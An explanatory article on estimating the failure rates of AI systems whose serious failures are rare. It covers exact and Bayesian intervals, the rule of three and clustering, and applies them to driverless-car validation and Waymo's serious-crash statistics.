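# Measuring the Error of AI Systems Whose Serious Failures Are Rare

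## Why one period says little about a rare failure

Some AI systems fail seriously only once in thousands or millions of uses. A driverless car may travel a very long distance between crashes that badly injure someone, and a language model may answer a great many questions before one answer does real harm. The failures that matter most are also the ones observed least often, and an unchanged system can have none in one month and three in another. Surgeons, engineers and weather forecasters faced this statistical problem long before AI.

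A failure is any event that meets a definition written down before counting starts, such as a crash with an airbag deployment or a cancer that a screening program missed. Exposure is the amount of use during which failures are counted, measured in units such as miles, patients, forecasts or queries. The observed failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure. The true failure rate is the value the observed rate would approach if exposure grew without limit and nothing else changed. The observed rate is only an estimate of the true rate, which nobody can observe directly.

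A plain failure rate ignores severity, the amount of harm a failure does. A scraped bumper and a death each count as one failure. The usual remedy is to count serious failures separately, but that leaves even fewer events to measure. Separate counts also fail where a few losses can outweigh all the rest, as in a business like Zillow's house buying.

### One month of a system that fails once in 10,000 uses

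Take a system that fails on average once in 10,000 uses, with customers who use it 10,000 times a month. Suppose that every use carries the same chance of failure, $p = 1/10{,}000$, that one use has no bearing on another, and that every failure gets into the record. The number of failures $X$ in $n$ uses then follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(X = k) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

When $n$ is large and $p$ is small, almost nothing matters except their product $\lambda = np$, the expected count. The binomial distribution is then very close to the simpler Poisson distribution, which Ladislaus Bortkiewicz applied in 1898 to Prussian soldiers killed by horse kicks:

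$$P(X = k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda} \lambda^k}{k!}$$

Here $\lambda = 1$, so the chance of a month with no failures is $e^{-1}$, or 37%. The chance of exactly one is also 37%, of two 18%, and of three or more 8%. An analyst with a single month of data will therefore report a failure rate of zero more than a third of the time, and at least three times the true rate about one time in twelve. Comparing consecutive months is no safer, because in roughly one pair in ten the count drops from two or more to none by chance, and a team that had shipped a fix in between would naturally credit the fix.

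A month's failure count varies at random even when the operator counts every failure, because the same circumstances could have produced a different number. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) applies this reasoning to deaths, which it also counts completely. In its standards for publishing death rates, CDC (2024) treats the number of deaths that occurred as one of many possible results, and *Health, United States* attaches standard errors to deaths to account for this random variation.

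The size of the variation follows from a property of the Poisson distribution: its variance equals its mean. The standard deviation of the count is $\sqrt{\lambda}$, so the relative standard error, meaning the standard deviation as a share of the expected count, is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\lambda}}{\lambda} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda}}$$

After one month that is 100%. After a year, with 12 expected failures, it is 29%. Getting down to 10% takes about 100 failures, which would take this system eight years and four months. (The CDC's standards describe random variation as a problem for death counts below perhaps 100, the same order of magnitude.) The formula no longer includes exposure, so four crashes in ten million miles determine a crash rate no more precisely, in relative terms, than four missed tumours among a few thousand patients determine a miss rate.

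### Exact intervals

A confidence interval turns this variation into a range. To build an exact 95% interval from a count of $c$ failures, one looks for two expected counts. The lower limit is the expected count at which $c$ or more failures would turn up only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the expected count at which $c$ or fewer would turn up only 2.5% of the time. Trial and error will find both, but there is a shortcut through the chi-squared distribution:

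$$\lambda_{\text{lower}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\chi^2_{0.025,\;2c} \qquad \lambda_{\text{upper}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\chi^2_{0.975,\;2(c+1)}$$

*Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable*, a teaching sheet, tabulates limits for counts up to 30 and includes a worked example with six events, for which the limits are 2.20 and 13.06. Dividing both limits by the exposure gives an interval for the rate. If the system above fails once in a month, the interval is 0.03 to 5.57 failures per 10,000 uses, and the upper limit is about 200 times the lower.

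The binomial version of the same construction is the Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934. For $x$ failures in $n$ uses, its lower limit is the 2.5% quantile of Beta$(x,\, n-x+1)$ and its upper limit is the 97.5% quantile of Beta$(x+1,\, n-x)$. At 10,000 uses it agrees with the Poisson interval to the precision normally reported. The two differ in small tests; with no failures in 20 uses, for example, the Poisson upper limit is 18% and the Clopper–Pearson limit is 17%.

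According to the statistical glossary of Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre, the method for computing 95% confidence intervals produces an interval that contains the true value 95% of the time, but any single interval either contains it or does not.

### When nothing has failed

A record with no failures has a short formula of its own. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of getting through $n$ independent uses without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record solves

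$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = -2.996$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is approximately $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Even at $n = 20$, the rule gives 15%, close to the exact 14%. The 3 comes from a one-sided 95% bound, which puts the whole 5% error on the high side. A two-sided 95% interval puts 2.5% on each side, so its upper limit when no failures are observed is about $3.69/n$.

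The rule became well known in medicine because surgeons kept publishing series of operations with no serious complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder, none of which had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The highest risk compatible with the data ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series. One of the papers had called keyhole surgery the method of choice for removing an appendix, which Eypasch considered premature if the conclusion rested on a single study.

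For the system that fails once in 10,000 uses, a month without a failure supports only the claim that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 uses, or three months, without a failure, and a system whose true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of running that long without one. The same arithmetic determines the size of a trial meant to find a hazard. A post on a blog of the medical journal BMJ gives 3,000 patients as the number needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a drug reaction that affects 1 patient in 1,000.

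The bound is easy to misuse as an estimate. Suppose engineers track ten kinds of failure and see none in $n$ uses. Adding the ten separate bounds gives $30/n$ for the chance of any failure, but applying the rule once to all ten kinds together gives $3/n$. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects to the rule because its pessimism compounds when someone combines several probabilities, and because comparisons between treatments become incoherent when one side's risk is an upper bound and the other's is an ordinary estimate.

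### The Bayesian interval

A Bayesian analysis avoids treating a bound as an estimate, but it requires a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible rate was before the data were collected. The Jeffreys prior, Beta$(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, is a standard choice for an analyst who wants to add as little information as possible. After $x$ failures in $n$ uses, it becomes the posterior distribution Beta$(x+\tfrac12,\, n-x+\tfrac12)$, and cutting 2.5% from each end leaves a 95% interval. With no failures, the convention is to start the interval at zero. For Poisson counts, a gamma distribution takes the place of the beta. Unlike a confidence interval, this interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, provided one accepts the prior.

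The choice of prior hardly matters when there are a dozen failures, but it matters a good deal when there are none. After a month without failures, the Jeffreys prior gives a posterior mean of about 0.5 failures per 10,000 uses, while a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, gives about 1, even though both priors are supposed to be uninformative. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that, because of such conflicts, analysts should build what they know into the prior and carry the whole posterior into later decisions, rather than rely on a cautious upper bound. That is good advice where earlier experience is relevant, as with a new version of a familiar surgical technique. For a new AI system, the prior is likely to be disputed, particularly when the developer proposes it, so it makes sense to publish the exact interval as well.

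### Why the textbook interval fails

The interval in most introductory textbooks relies on the normal distribution. With observed rate $\hat p = x/n$, it is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The table sets it beside the exact and Jeffreys intervals for the running example, with everything in failures per 10,000 uses.

| Record | Observed rate | Exact 95% | Jeffreys 95% | Textbook normal 95% |
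|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in a month | 0 | 0 to 3.69 | 0 to 2.51 | 0 to 0 |
| 1 failure in a month | 1 | 0.03 to 5.57 | 0.11 to 4.67 | −0.96 to 2.96 |
| 3 failures in a month | 3 | 0.62 to 8.77 | 0.84 to 8.01 | −0.39 to 6.39 |
| 12 failures in a year | 1 | 0.52 to 1.75 | 0.55 to 1.69 | 0.43 to 1.57 |
| 100 failures in 100 months | 1 | 0.81 to 1.22 | 0.82 to 1.21 | 0.80 to 1.20 |

The three methods agree once the count reaches 100 failures. At low counts, the normal interval includes impossible negative rates, and after a month without failures it has zero width. Since 37% of months have no failures, a nominal 95% interval computed every month would contain the true rate only 63% of the time.

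More data does not steadily fix this problem. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) reports the interval's coverage, the share of repetitions in which it contains the true rate, when that rate is 0.005. Coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 trials and then drops to 79.2% at 592. It drops because an interval built on one failure ends at about 2.96 expected failures (second row of the table), and the true expected count reaches 2.96 at 592 trials. The interval then misses the true rate in every data set with exactly one failure, which is about 15% of them. Textbooks often advise using the interval only when the expected count is at least 5 or 10. Nobody can check that condition without knowing the true rate, and Brown and colleagues showed that even with an expected count of 5 or more, coverage can still fall to 87.5% however large the sample.

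The same mistake is common in tests of language models. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tests the normal interval, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies, on 80,000 simulated data sets of 3 to 100 questions. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. But the simulated accuracies were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so few of the models failed rarely. When the true failure rate is 1%, intervals from 100 questions contain the true accuracy about 63% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data thousands of times, do no better when the data contain no failures, because resampling successes yields only successes.

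Which interval to use instead is partly a matter of taste. For samples of up to 40, Brown and colleagues preferred the Jeffreys interval or one that Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927. For larger samples, they recommended a simplified relative of Wilson's. They called the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" because its coverage is often well above 95%. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Wilson's interval or a simple Bayesian one. But both recommendations are for proportions in general. When the expected number of failures is about 0.18, the coverage of Wilson's interval drops to 84%, because a single failure pushes its lower end above the true rate. Expected numbers well below one are normal for serious failures in short tests. For safety claims, the Clopper–Pearson interval is usually the better choice despite its extra width, because its coverage never falls below the stated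 level.

### Pooling several periods

Combining months gives more failures to work with, and the correct way to combine them is to divide total failures by total exposure. Averaging the monthly rates is a common error. Suppose a system has 1 failure in 1,000 uses during its launch month and 10 failures in 100,000 uses the month after. The monthly rates are 10 and 1 per 10,000, and their average is 5.5. The pooled rate is 11 failures in 101,000 uses, or 1.1 per 10,000. Averaging gives one failure in the small month as much weight as a hundred in the large one. If the true rate was 1 per 10,000 throughout, neither method is biased, but the standard error of the average is about five times that of the pooled rate.

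Pooling assumes that the periods share one true rate, and the data allow a rough check. Multiply the pooled rate by each period's exposure to get its expected count $E_j$, compare that with the observed count $O_j$, and add up

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \frac{(O_j - E_j)^2}{E_j}$$

over the $J$ periods. If the rate was constant, the sum should look like a draw from a chi-squared distribution with $J-1$ degrees of freedom. (For failures per use, Idaho National Laboratory's layout gives each period a second cell for its successes, but when failures are rare those cells add almost nothing.) Twelve months with counts of 0, 2, 1, 0, 1, 3, 0, 1, 1, 0, 2 and 1 look uneven to the eye. Their sum is 10, against a 5% threshold of 19.7, so one constant rate explains them comfortably. Nine clean months followed by counts of 3, 4 and 5 have the same total of 12 failures and the same pooled rate, but the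 sum is 38, far beyond chance. With expected counts this low the chi-squared approximation is crude, and a better method is to have a computer scatter the 12 failures over the months at random, in proportion to exposure, many thousands of times, and see how often the sum comes out as large.

When failures are few, passing the test is only weak evidence that the rate is constant. Suppose the true rate doubled halfway through the year and the record showed 4 failures in the first half and 8 in the second, as expected. A constant rate would produce a split at least that uneven 39% of the time. The test also ignores the order of the months, so it is poor at detecting slow drift. Deciding how far back to pool data when the rate may be changing is harder, and this problem arises from season to season with DeepMind's hurricane forecasts.

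### Failures that come in groups

All of these formulas treat uses as independent, and real uses often come in related groups: the queries in one conversation, the scans from one hospital, the trips of one fleet on one software version. Let each group contain $m$ observations, and let $r$ be the correlation between any two observations in the same group. If a single observation has variance $\sigma^2$, the total for a group has variance

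$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)r\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1 + (m-1)r]$$

which is $1+(m-1)r$ times what independence would give. So $n$ observations carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent ones, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective sample size. Suppose the 10,000 monthly uses arrive as 1,000 conversations of ten queries each. With $r = 0.1$, the month is worth 5,263 independent uses, and the relative standard error after a year rises from 29% to 40%. With $r = 1$, where a conversation fails throughout or not at all, it is worth 1,000.

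When a group is large, even a small correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size. If all 10,000 uses in a month share one software update and $r$ is only 0.001, the effective sample size is 909. At that correlation, one failure raises the chance of failure in any other use that month from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000. A bug in an update might have roughly this effect.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated the equivalent problem in language-model tests, where several questions concern one passage of text and a hard passage lowers the scores on all of them. A standard correction estimates the correlation from the data and widens the normal interval to match, but in small samples the corrected intervals still missed their stated coverage. When there are no failures, the correction does nothing, because the data contain no evidence about whether failures cluster. The value of $r$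 must then come from another source, such as an earlier version of the system or a milder, more frequent kind of failure.

### Failures that nobody records

Missing reports cause an error that more exposure cannot correct. The BMJ blog notes that adverse events in medical trials are reported selectively or misinterpreted. Suppose operators record only half the failures of the system that fails once in 10,000 uses. A typical year shows 6 failures, and the exact interval, 0.18 to 1.09 per 10,000, still just includes the true rate of 1. Ten years show 60 failures, and the interval narrows to between 0.38 and 0.64, which excludes the true rate. The records would also pass the test for a common rate if reporting was equally poor in every period. Finding the missing failures requires matching these records against a second set, such as insurance claims or hospital admissions.

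## Driverless cars before deployment: what failure-free testing can prove

Before driverless cars carry passengers, a regulator would like to know how often they will kill someone. The natural evidence is test driving, and the best possible result is a record with no deaths. In their 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how long that record would have to be.

### 275 million miles

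Their baseline was the death rate on American roads in 2013, when 32,719 people died in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Their calculation is the rule of three in reverse. It fixes the rate at this baseline, treats miles as independent and equally risky, and solves for the exposure $n$ that would leave only a 5% chance of a clean record:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx \frac{-2.996}{-1.09\times10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

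A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the distance. Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015. Milder failures take far fewer miles to rule out because human drivers have them more often. For reported injuries, the test would require 3.9 million miles without one.

Kalra and Paddock call 275 million miles a lower bound, since real cars will sometimes kill people. Most good cars would also fail a test that required them to drive that far without a death. A car twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22% chance of passing, and a car 20% safer has a 9% chance.

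A fairer test lets deaths happen and asks whether the rate is below the baseline. Let $\lambda_0$ be the human rate and $\lambda_1$ the car's true rate. With a normal approximation to the count, the exposure required is

$$n = \lambda_1\left(\frac{z_\alpha+z_\beta}{\lambda_0-\lambda_1}\right)^2$$

Here $z_\alpha = 1.645$ gives at most a 5% chance of declaring a car safer than people when it is only as safe, and $z_\beta = 0.842$ gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. If the car is 20% safer, $\lambda_1$ is 0.872 per 100 million miles and $n$ is 11 billion miles. The report's often-quoted figure of 5 billion miles leaves out $z_\beta$, so a test of that length would miss the improvement half the time. For a 5% improvement, $n$ is 215 billion miles, nineteen times as much, because the formula squares the difference between the two rates.

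*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the normal approximation is inaccurate when crashes are few. That is true in general, but it makes little difference here. The 275 million miles do not depend on the approximation, and an exact Poisson calculation for the 20% improvement gives about 13 billion miles instead of 11 billion. A bigger problem is that about 99 people would be expected to die during the longer test, and nobody could run it before deployment because driving that many miles amounts to deployment.

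### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers had faced the same problem with stricter targets. The usual requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defended this number as reasonable because, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. But by the rule of three, showing that one system meets the target takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on a single machine.

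Also in 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli did the calculation for a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. At that failure rate, the expected wait for a single failure is 1.14 million years with one computer on test and 114 years with 10,000. They then examined how engineers hoped to avoid the wait.

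One approach was to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 as testers removed six bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend line to those figures and calculated that the program would meet the target after 23 bugs had been removed, but the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that returns diminish because bugs that cause frequent failures appear early and get fixed, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In data from a command and control system, testing for twelve times as long raised the mean time to failure less than fourfold.

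Redundancy does not solve the testing problem either. If separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote, the system fails only when most of them fail together. That would almost never happen if the versions failed independently, but experiments showed that they don't. Some inputs are hard for every team, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. Measuring how much more likely requires the same impossible amount of testing.

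### An even chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini also derived what a clean record says about the future. Suppose failures arrive at a constant unknown rate $\lambda$, so that the chance of none in $t_0$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t_0}$. Take a uniform prior, $p(\lambda)=1$ for every rate from zero upwards. (Its total probability is infinite, but the posterior is a proper distribution.) After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the posterior is

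$$p(\lambda \mid \text{no failures}) = t_0\,e^{-\lambda t_0}$$

The chance of surviving a further $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$ for any given rate, and averaging over the posterior gives

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\; t_0\,e^{-\lambda t_0}\,d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

At $t=t_0$ this probability is one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running another thousand without failure, and an even chance of running a billion more requires a billion failure-free hours of testing.

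The authors admit that the prior is unrealistic. The Jeffreys prior gives a more favourable result, but it only extends the even chance to three times the length of the test, and the required time is several orders of magnitude longer than the test. An informative prior does not solve the problem either. They looked for one that would let an observer conclude, from 1,000 failure-free hours, that a system had an even chance of lasting a million. One that worked already gave the system a 46% chance of lasting that long before the test began, so the test raised the chance by only about four percentage points.

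### The worst prior consistent with what the assessor believes

If the conclusion depends so heavily on prior belief, it matters how the assessor states that belief. Nobody has grounds for all the detail that a full prior distribution requires. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Strigini and other researchers developed for systems such as nuclear reactor protection, requires much less detail. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended it to driverless cars and to records that include failures.

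The assessor begins with two statements about the unknown death rate per mile, $X$. The first is a confidence $\theta$ that the car meets its engineering goal, $X\le\varepsilon$. The second is a lower bound $p_l$ on $X$, which applies to every car because tyres burst and engines fail however good the software is. Infinitely many priors fit these statements. The method uses the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence that $X\le p$ after $k$ deaths in $n$ miles. If the two statements hold, the confidence given by the right prior cannot be lower.

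The theorem is that, for a claim no stricter than the goal, the worst prior puts all its probability on two rates: $\theta$ on some $x_1$ between $p_l$ and $\varepsilon$, and $1-\theta$ on some $x_3$ above $\varepsilon$. The lowest possible confidence is then

$$\frac{\theta\,x_1^k(1-x_1)^{n-k}}{\theta\,x_1^k(1-x_1)^{n-k}+(1-\theta)\,x_3^k(1-x_3)^{n-k}}$$

With no deaths, $x_1=\varepsilon$ and $x_3$ sits at $p$, just on the wrong side of the claim. The reason is easy to follow. A clean record favours lower rates, so the good car gains least from the record if it is only just good enough. The bad car loses least if it is only just too dangerous. Any probability placed between $\varepsilon$ and $p$ would count in favour of the claim, so the worst prior places none there. Setting the expression equal to the desired confidence $c$ and solving for $n$ gives

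$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)$$

In the paper's example, the claim is that the car matches human drivers ($p=1.09\times10^{-8}$), the goal is a car a hundred times safer ($\varepsilon=1.09\times10^{-10}$), and the floor is $10^{-15}$. To reach 95% confidence in the claim, an assessor needs 69 million fatality-free miles if they are 90% confident of the goal before testing, and 476 million if they are 10% confident. The other entries in the table follow from the same theorem, except for the last row, which is the classical calculation.

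| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than people | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 1.96 billion |
| 50% | 273 million | 1.76 billion |
| 90% | 69 million | 1.56 billion |
| 95% | none | 1.49 billion |
| No prior (classical test) | 275 million | 435 million |

RAND's figure corresponds to an assessor who thinks the car is about as likely to meet the goal as not. An assessor who is 95% sure before testing that the car is a hundred times safer than people needs no testing, because they are already 95% sure that it is at least as safe. In the 90% row, 69 million miles of driving raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%.

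If one death occurs during testing, the required mileage depends on the floor, which is the lowest death rate the assessor allows. The worst prior now puts a good car at that floor, and a death makes a rate as low as one in $10^{15}$ miles almost impossible to believe. Raising the floor from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-12}$ deaths per mile cuts the requirement from 1.56 billion miles to 0.92 billion. This is a problem for the method because no road test could tell the two floors apart.

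Zhao and colleagues warn that the prior giving the lowest confidence in a bound on the failure rate is not the one giving the highest expected failure rate. An assessor who uses one in place of the other gets an answer that looks cautious but is too optimistic.

### Where 90% confidence would come from

The paper proposes relying on the car's safety subsystem. The machine-learned driver may be impossible to verify, but a simple monitor that brings the car to a safe stop could be small enough to verify by conventional methods. The assessor would then find what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, had turned out to be free of dangerous faults, and lower that fraction to allow for doubts about the data. Failure-free simulation could raise it again.

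The weak point is the development method's track record. Littlewood and Strigini had shown that if a method has succeeded in all of $n$ past projects, and the assessor starts from a uniform prior on its success rate, the chance that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Eight successes with no failures give 90%. But success here means a car a hundred times safer than human drivers, and confirming that for one earlier car would take about 27 billion fatality-free miles. Experience with small, well-understood monitors might accumulate faster if people recorded it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that after twenty years nobody was collecting figures even on how often properties that engineers had "proved" of programs turned out to be false.

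They also answered readers who thought their earlier paper had set a fixed limit on what testing can show. They wrote that it had not, and that the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but the main doubt about such tests is whether the simulation and the program that judges its results can be trusted. Zhao and colleagues concede that how to justify strong enough prior beliefs still "requires investigation". Although their theorem guarantees the arithmetic, the 90% is still a judgement that a regulator has to examine on its own merits.

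### What a software update does to the record

All of these calculations apply to a car that doesn't change, but developers change the software throughout testing. Strictly, each version has its own failure rate and starts with no driving record. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on the harm it might do.

A steady trend of improvement does not prove that a car is safe. Zhao and colleagues had earlier fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo's reports of disengagements, the occasions when control passes to the human safety driver. They found the forecasts useful for planning tests but reject them as evidence of safety. An update can break the trend, and the model's forecasts would not reflect the change until the next failure. Disengagements also depend on the safety driver, who may grow less attentive as the car improves.

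Their alternative adds to the method a confidence $\phi$ that the new version is no worse than the old. With $\theta=0.9$ and $\phi=0.99$, the worst prior has three points, with 89% probability that both versions meet the goal, 10% that both are only just too dangerous, and 1% that the old version is at the floor and the new one is only just too dangerous. Failure-free miles with the old version are evidence against the second possibility but not the third.

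Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the whole record carries over. At 99% confidence, the new version needs 19 million clean miles of its own, and at 80% it needs about 170 million, more than the 69 million required for a car with no history. Zhao and colleagues attribute this apparently absurd result to different starting beliefs. The assessor of the untried car has 90% confidence in its engineering goal, while the assessor of the update has only claimed that the new version is probably no worse than the old. They also accept that a comparison with a fresh start is informative. More strangely, an extremely long clean record for the old version eventually increases the testing the new one needs, because it makes it more likely that the old version was near perfect and therefore that the new one is worse.

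*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) lets the assessor hold a belief about the failure rate after the change as well. Its example is a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, where hazardous scenarios fall from 14% to 9% of the total. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. The old evidence then always helps, but not by much. 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count for about as much as 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off as the winter record grows. The paper leaves software updates to future work. The example is also a favourable case because weather statistics can support the belief that summer is easier, while no evidence that simple supports the belief that a retrained neural network is no worse.

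### When the test roads differ from the roads in use

Even without an update, the record applies only to the mix of conditions in which the car drove. Suppose 90% of the 275 million failure-free miles were on motorways and 10% in cities. The 27.5 million city miles are only enough to put an upper limit on the city death rate of about 11 per 100 million miles, ten times the human average. A company that then opened a taxi service downtown could not rely on the lower limit calculated from all 275 million miles.

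Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, argues that the chance of an accident per mile typically varies with road conditions, so the statistical model needs more than one unknown rate. Popov (2026), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, applies this criticism to single-rate models, including RAND's and the basic form of conservative Bayesian inference. The criticism is sound, but each extra rate needs its own evidence, so the total mileage required grows with the number of conditions.

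*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) follows the conservative tradition and restricts each assessment to one narrow set of conditions, such as dry city streets by day with one software version. It also tests the assumption that failures are independent. If a cautious assessor allows even a small doubt about that assumption, confidence in the car's safety rises with the length of a failure-free run, peaks, and then falls towards zero, so more of the same driving eventually stops helping. This happens because even a car with an unacceptable failure rate can go a long time without failing if conditions happen to stay easy.

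The same paper found that a supposedly conservative analysis can be too optimistic if a safety monitor's log records that the monitor failed but not whether it braked needlessly or missed a danger. To correct for this, the paper builds uncertainty about the missing detail into the calculation. Its results apply only to the periods between significant updates.

Testers can also choose difficult scenarios instead of waiting for them on the road. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, accept that this is more efficient than counting miles, but they want firmer rules for deciding when to stop testing and how much risk remains. Even with a statistical correction for the choice of scenarios, the result holds only if the simulator and the assumed driving conditions match reality, as the certification company DNV's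 *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* acknowledges.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that no method would remove all the uncertainty, and recommended pilot schemes with rules that change as evidence comes in. In 2022, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini worked out a version of this in which a small early deployment limits the harm and each failure-free period justifies a larger deployment. The formula for surviving a further $t$ hours, which also works in miles, shows why small steps are easier to defend. Under the uniform prior, 100 million failure-free miles give a 95% chance of another 5.3 million, but only an even chance of another 100 million.

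## Waymo's crash record: rates from few serious crashes

No developer could drive hundreds of millions of test miles before deployment, but Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, has driven that many since. According to its public safety page, its taxis had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, still the latest figure in late November. That is nearly RAND's 275 million miles, but RAND's test allowed no deaths. An Arizona newspaper report, *Data*, describes a federal crash record from September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them and drove off.

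Waymo compares its crash count with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury (841 fewer) and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death (55 fewer). These figures include injuries to anyone in the crash, regardless of who was at fault. A crash counts as serious if the police report lists someone as killed or incapacitated.

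### Three serious crashes where people would have had 58

The number of serious crashes can be calculated from the published figures. If Waymo had $c$ of them and human drivers would have had $E$, then $E - c$ is 55 and $c/E$ is 0.052. The only whole number that fits is $c = 3$, so $E$ is about 58. The exact 95% interval for three crashes is 0.62 to 8.77. Dividing by 58 gives a Waymo rate between 1% and 15% of the human rate, a reduction of 85% to 99%. The other rows of the table follow from the same steps.

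| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

These intervals treat the human rate as exact, although it comes from a finite number of crashes too. Waymo's own method allows for this. Let Waymo have $X$ crashes in $m_W$ miles and human drivers $Y$ crashes in $m_H$ miles, and let $\rho$ be the ratio of Waymo's true rate to the human one. If both counts are Poisson, then once the total $X+Y$ is known, $X$ follows a binomial distribution in which each crash is Waymo's with probability

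$$\pi = \frac{\rho\, m_W}{\rho\, m_W + m_H}$$

The Clopper–Pearson method gives limits for $\pi$, and each limit converts back to a limit for the ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{m_H}{m_W}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The refinement hardly matters here. In an example on its page, Waymo kept its own crashes and miles fixed and varied the human mileage. The interval barely changed once the human mileage passed 100 million, and the actual figure in that example was 17.8 billion. At about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, people would have some 3,800 serious crashes over that distance, which gives a relative standard error of 1.6%, compared with 58% for Waymo's three crashes.

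Waymo's estimated reduction in serious crashes has grown with each recent release. Waymo reported 92% at 170 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported 94% at 220 million, and the figure is now 95%. At the present human benchmark, human drivers would have had about 36, 47 and 58 serious crashes over those distances, so all three percentages are consistent with the same three Waymo crashes. The cars therefore seem to have gone the last 100 million miles without a serious crash. This is only weak evidence of improvement, because at a constant crash rate, all three crashes would have fallen in the first 170 million miles 25% of the time.

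The data for the newest months may also be incomplete, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report and lists it as "unknown" until then. If two of these "unknown" crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall to 91%, with an interval of 80% to 97%.

### City by city

Waymo also publishes rates for each city. The expected and observed counts below follow from those rates, and the last column gives the exact interval.

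| Area | Million miles | Expected serious crashes | Observed | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 33 | 2 | 1% to 22% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 | 0% to 37% |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9.5 | 1 | 0.3% to 59% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 0% to about 103% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 0% to about 194% |

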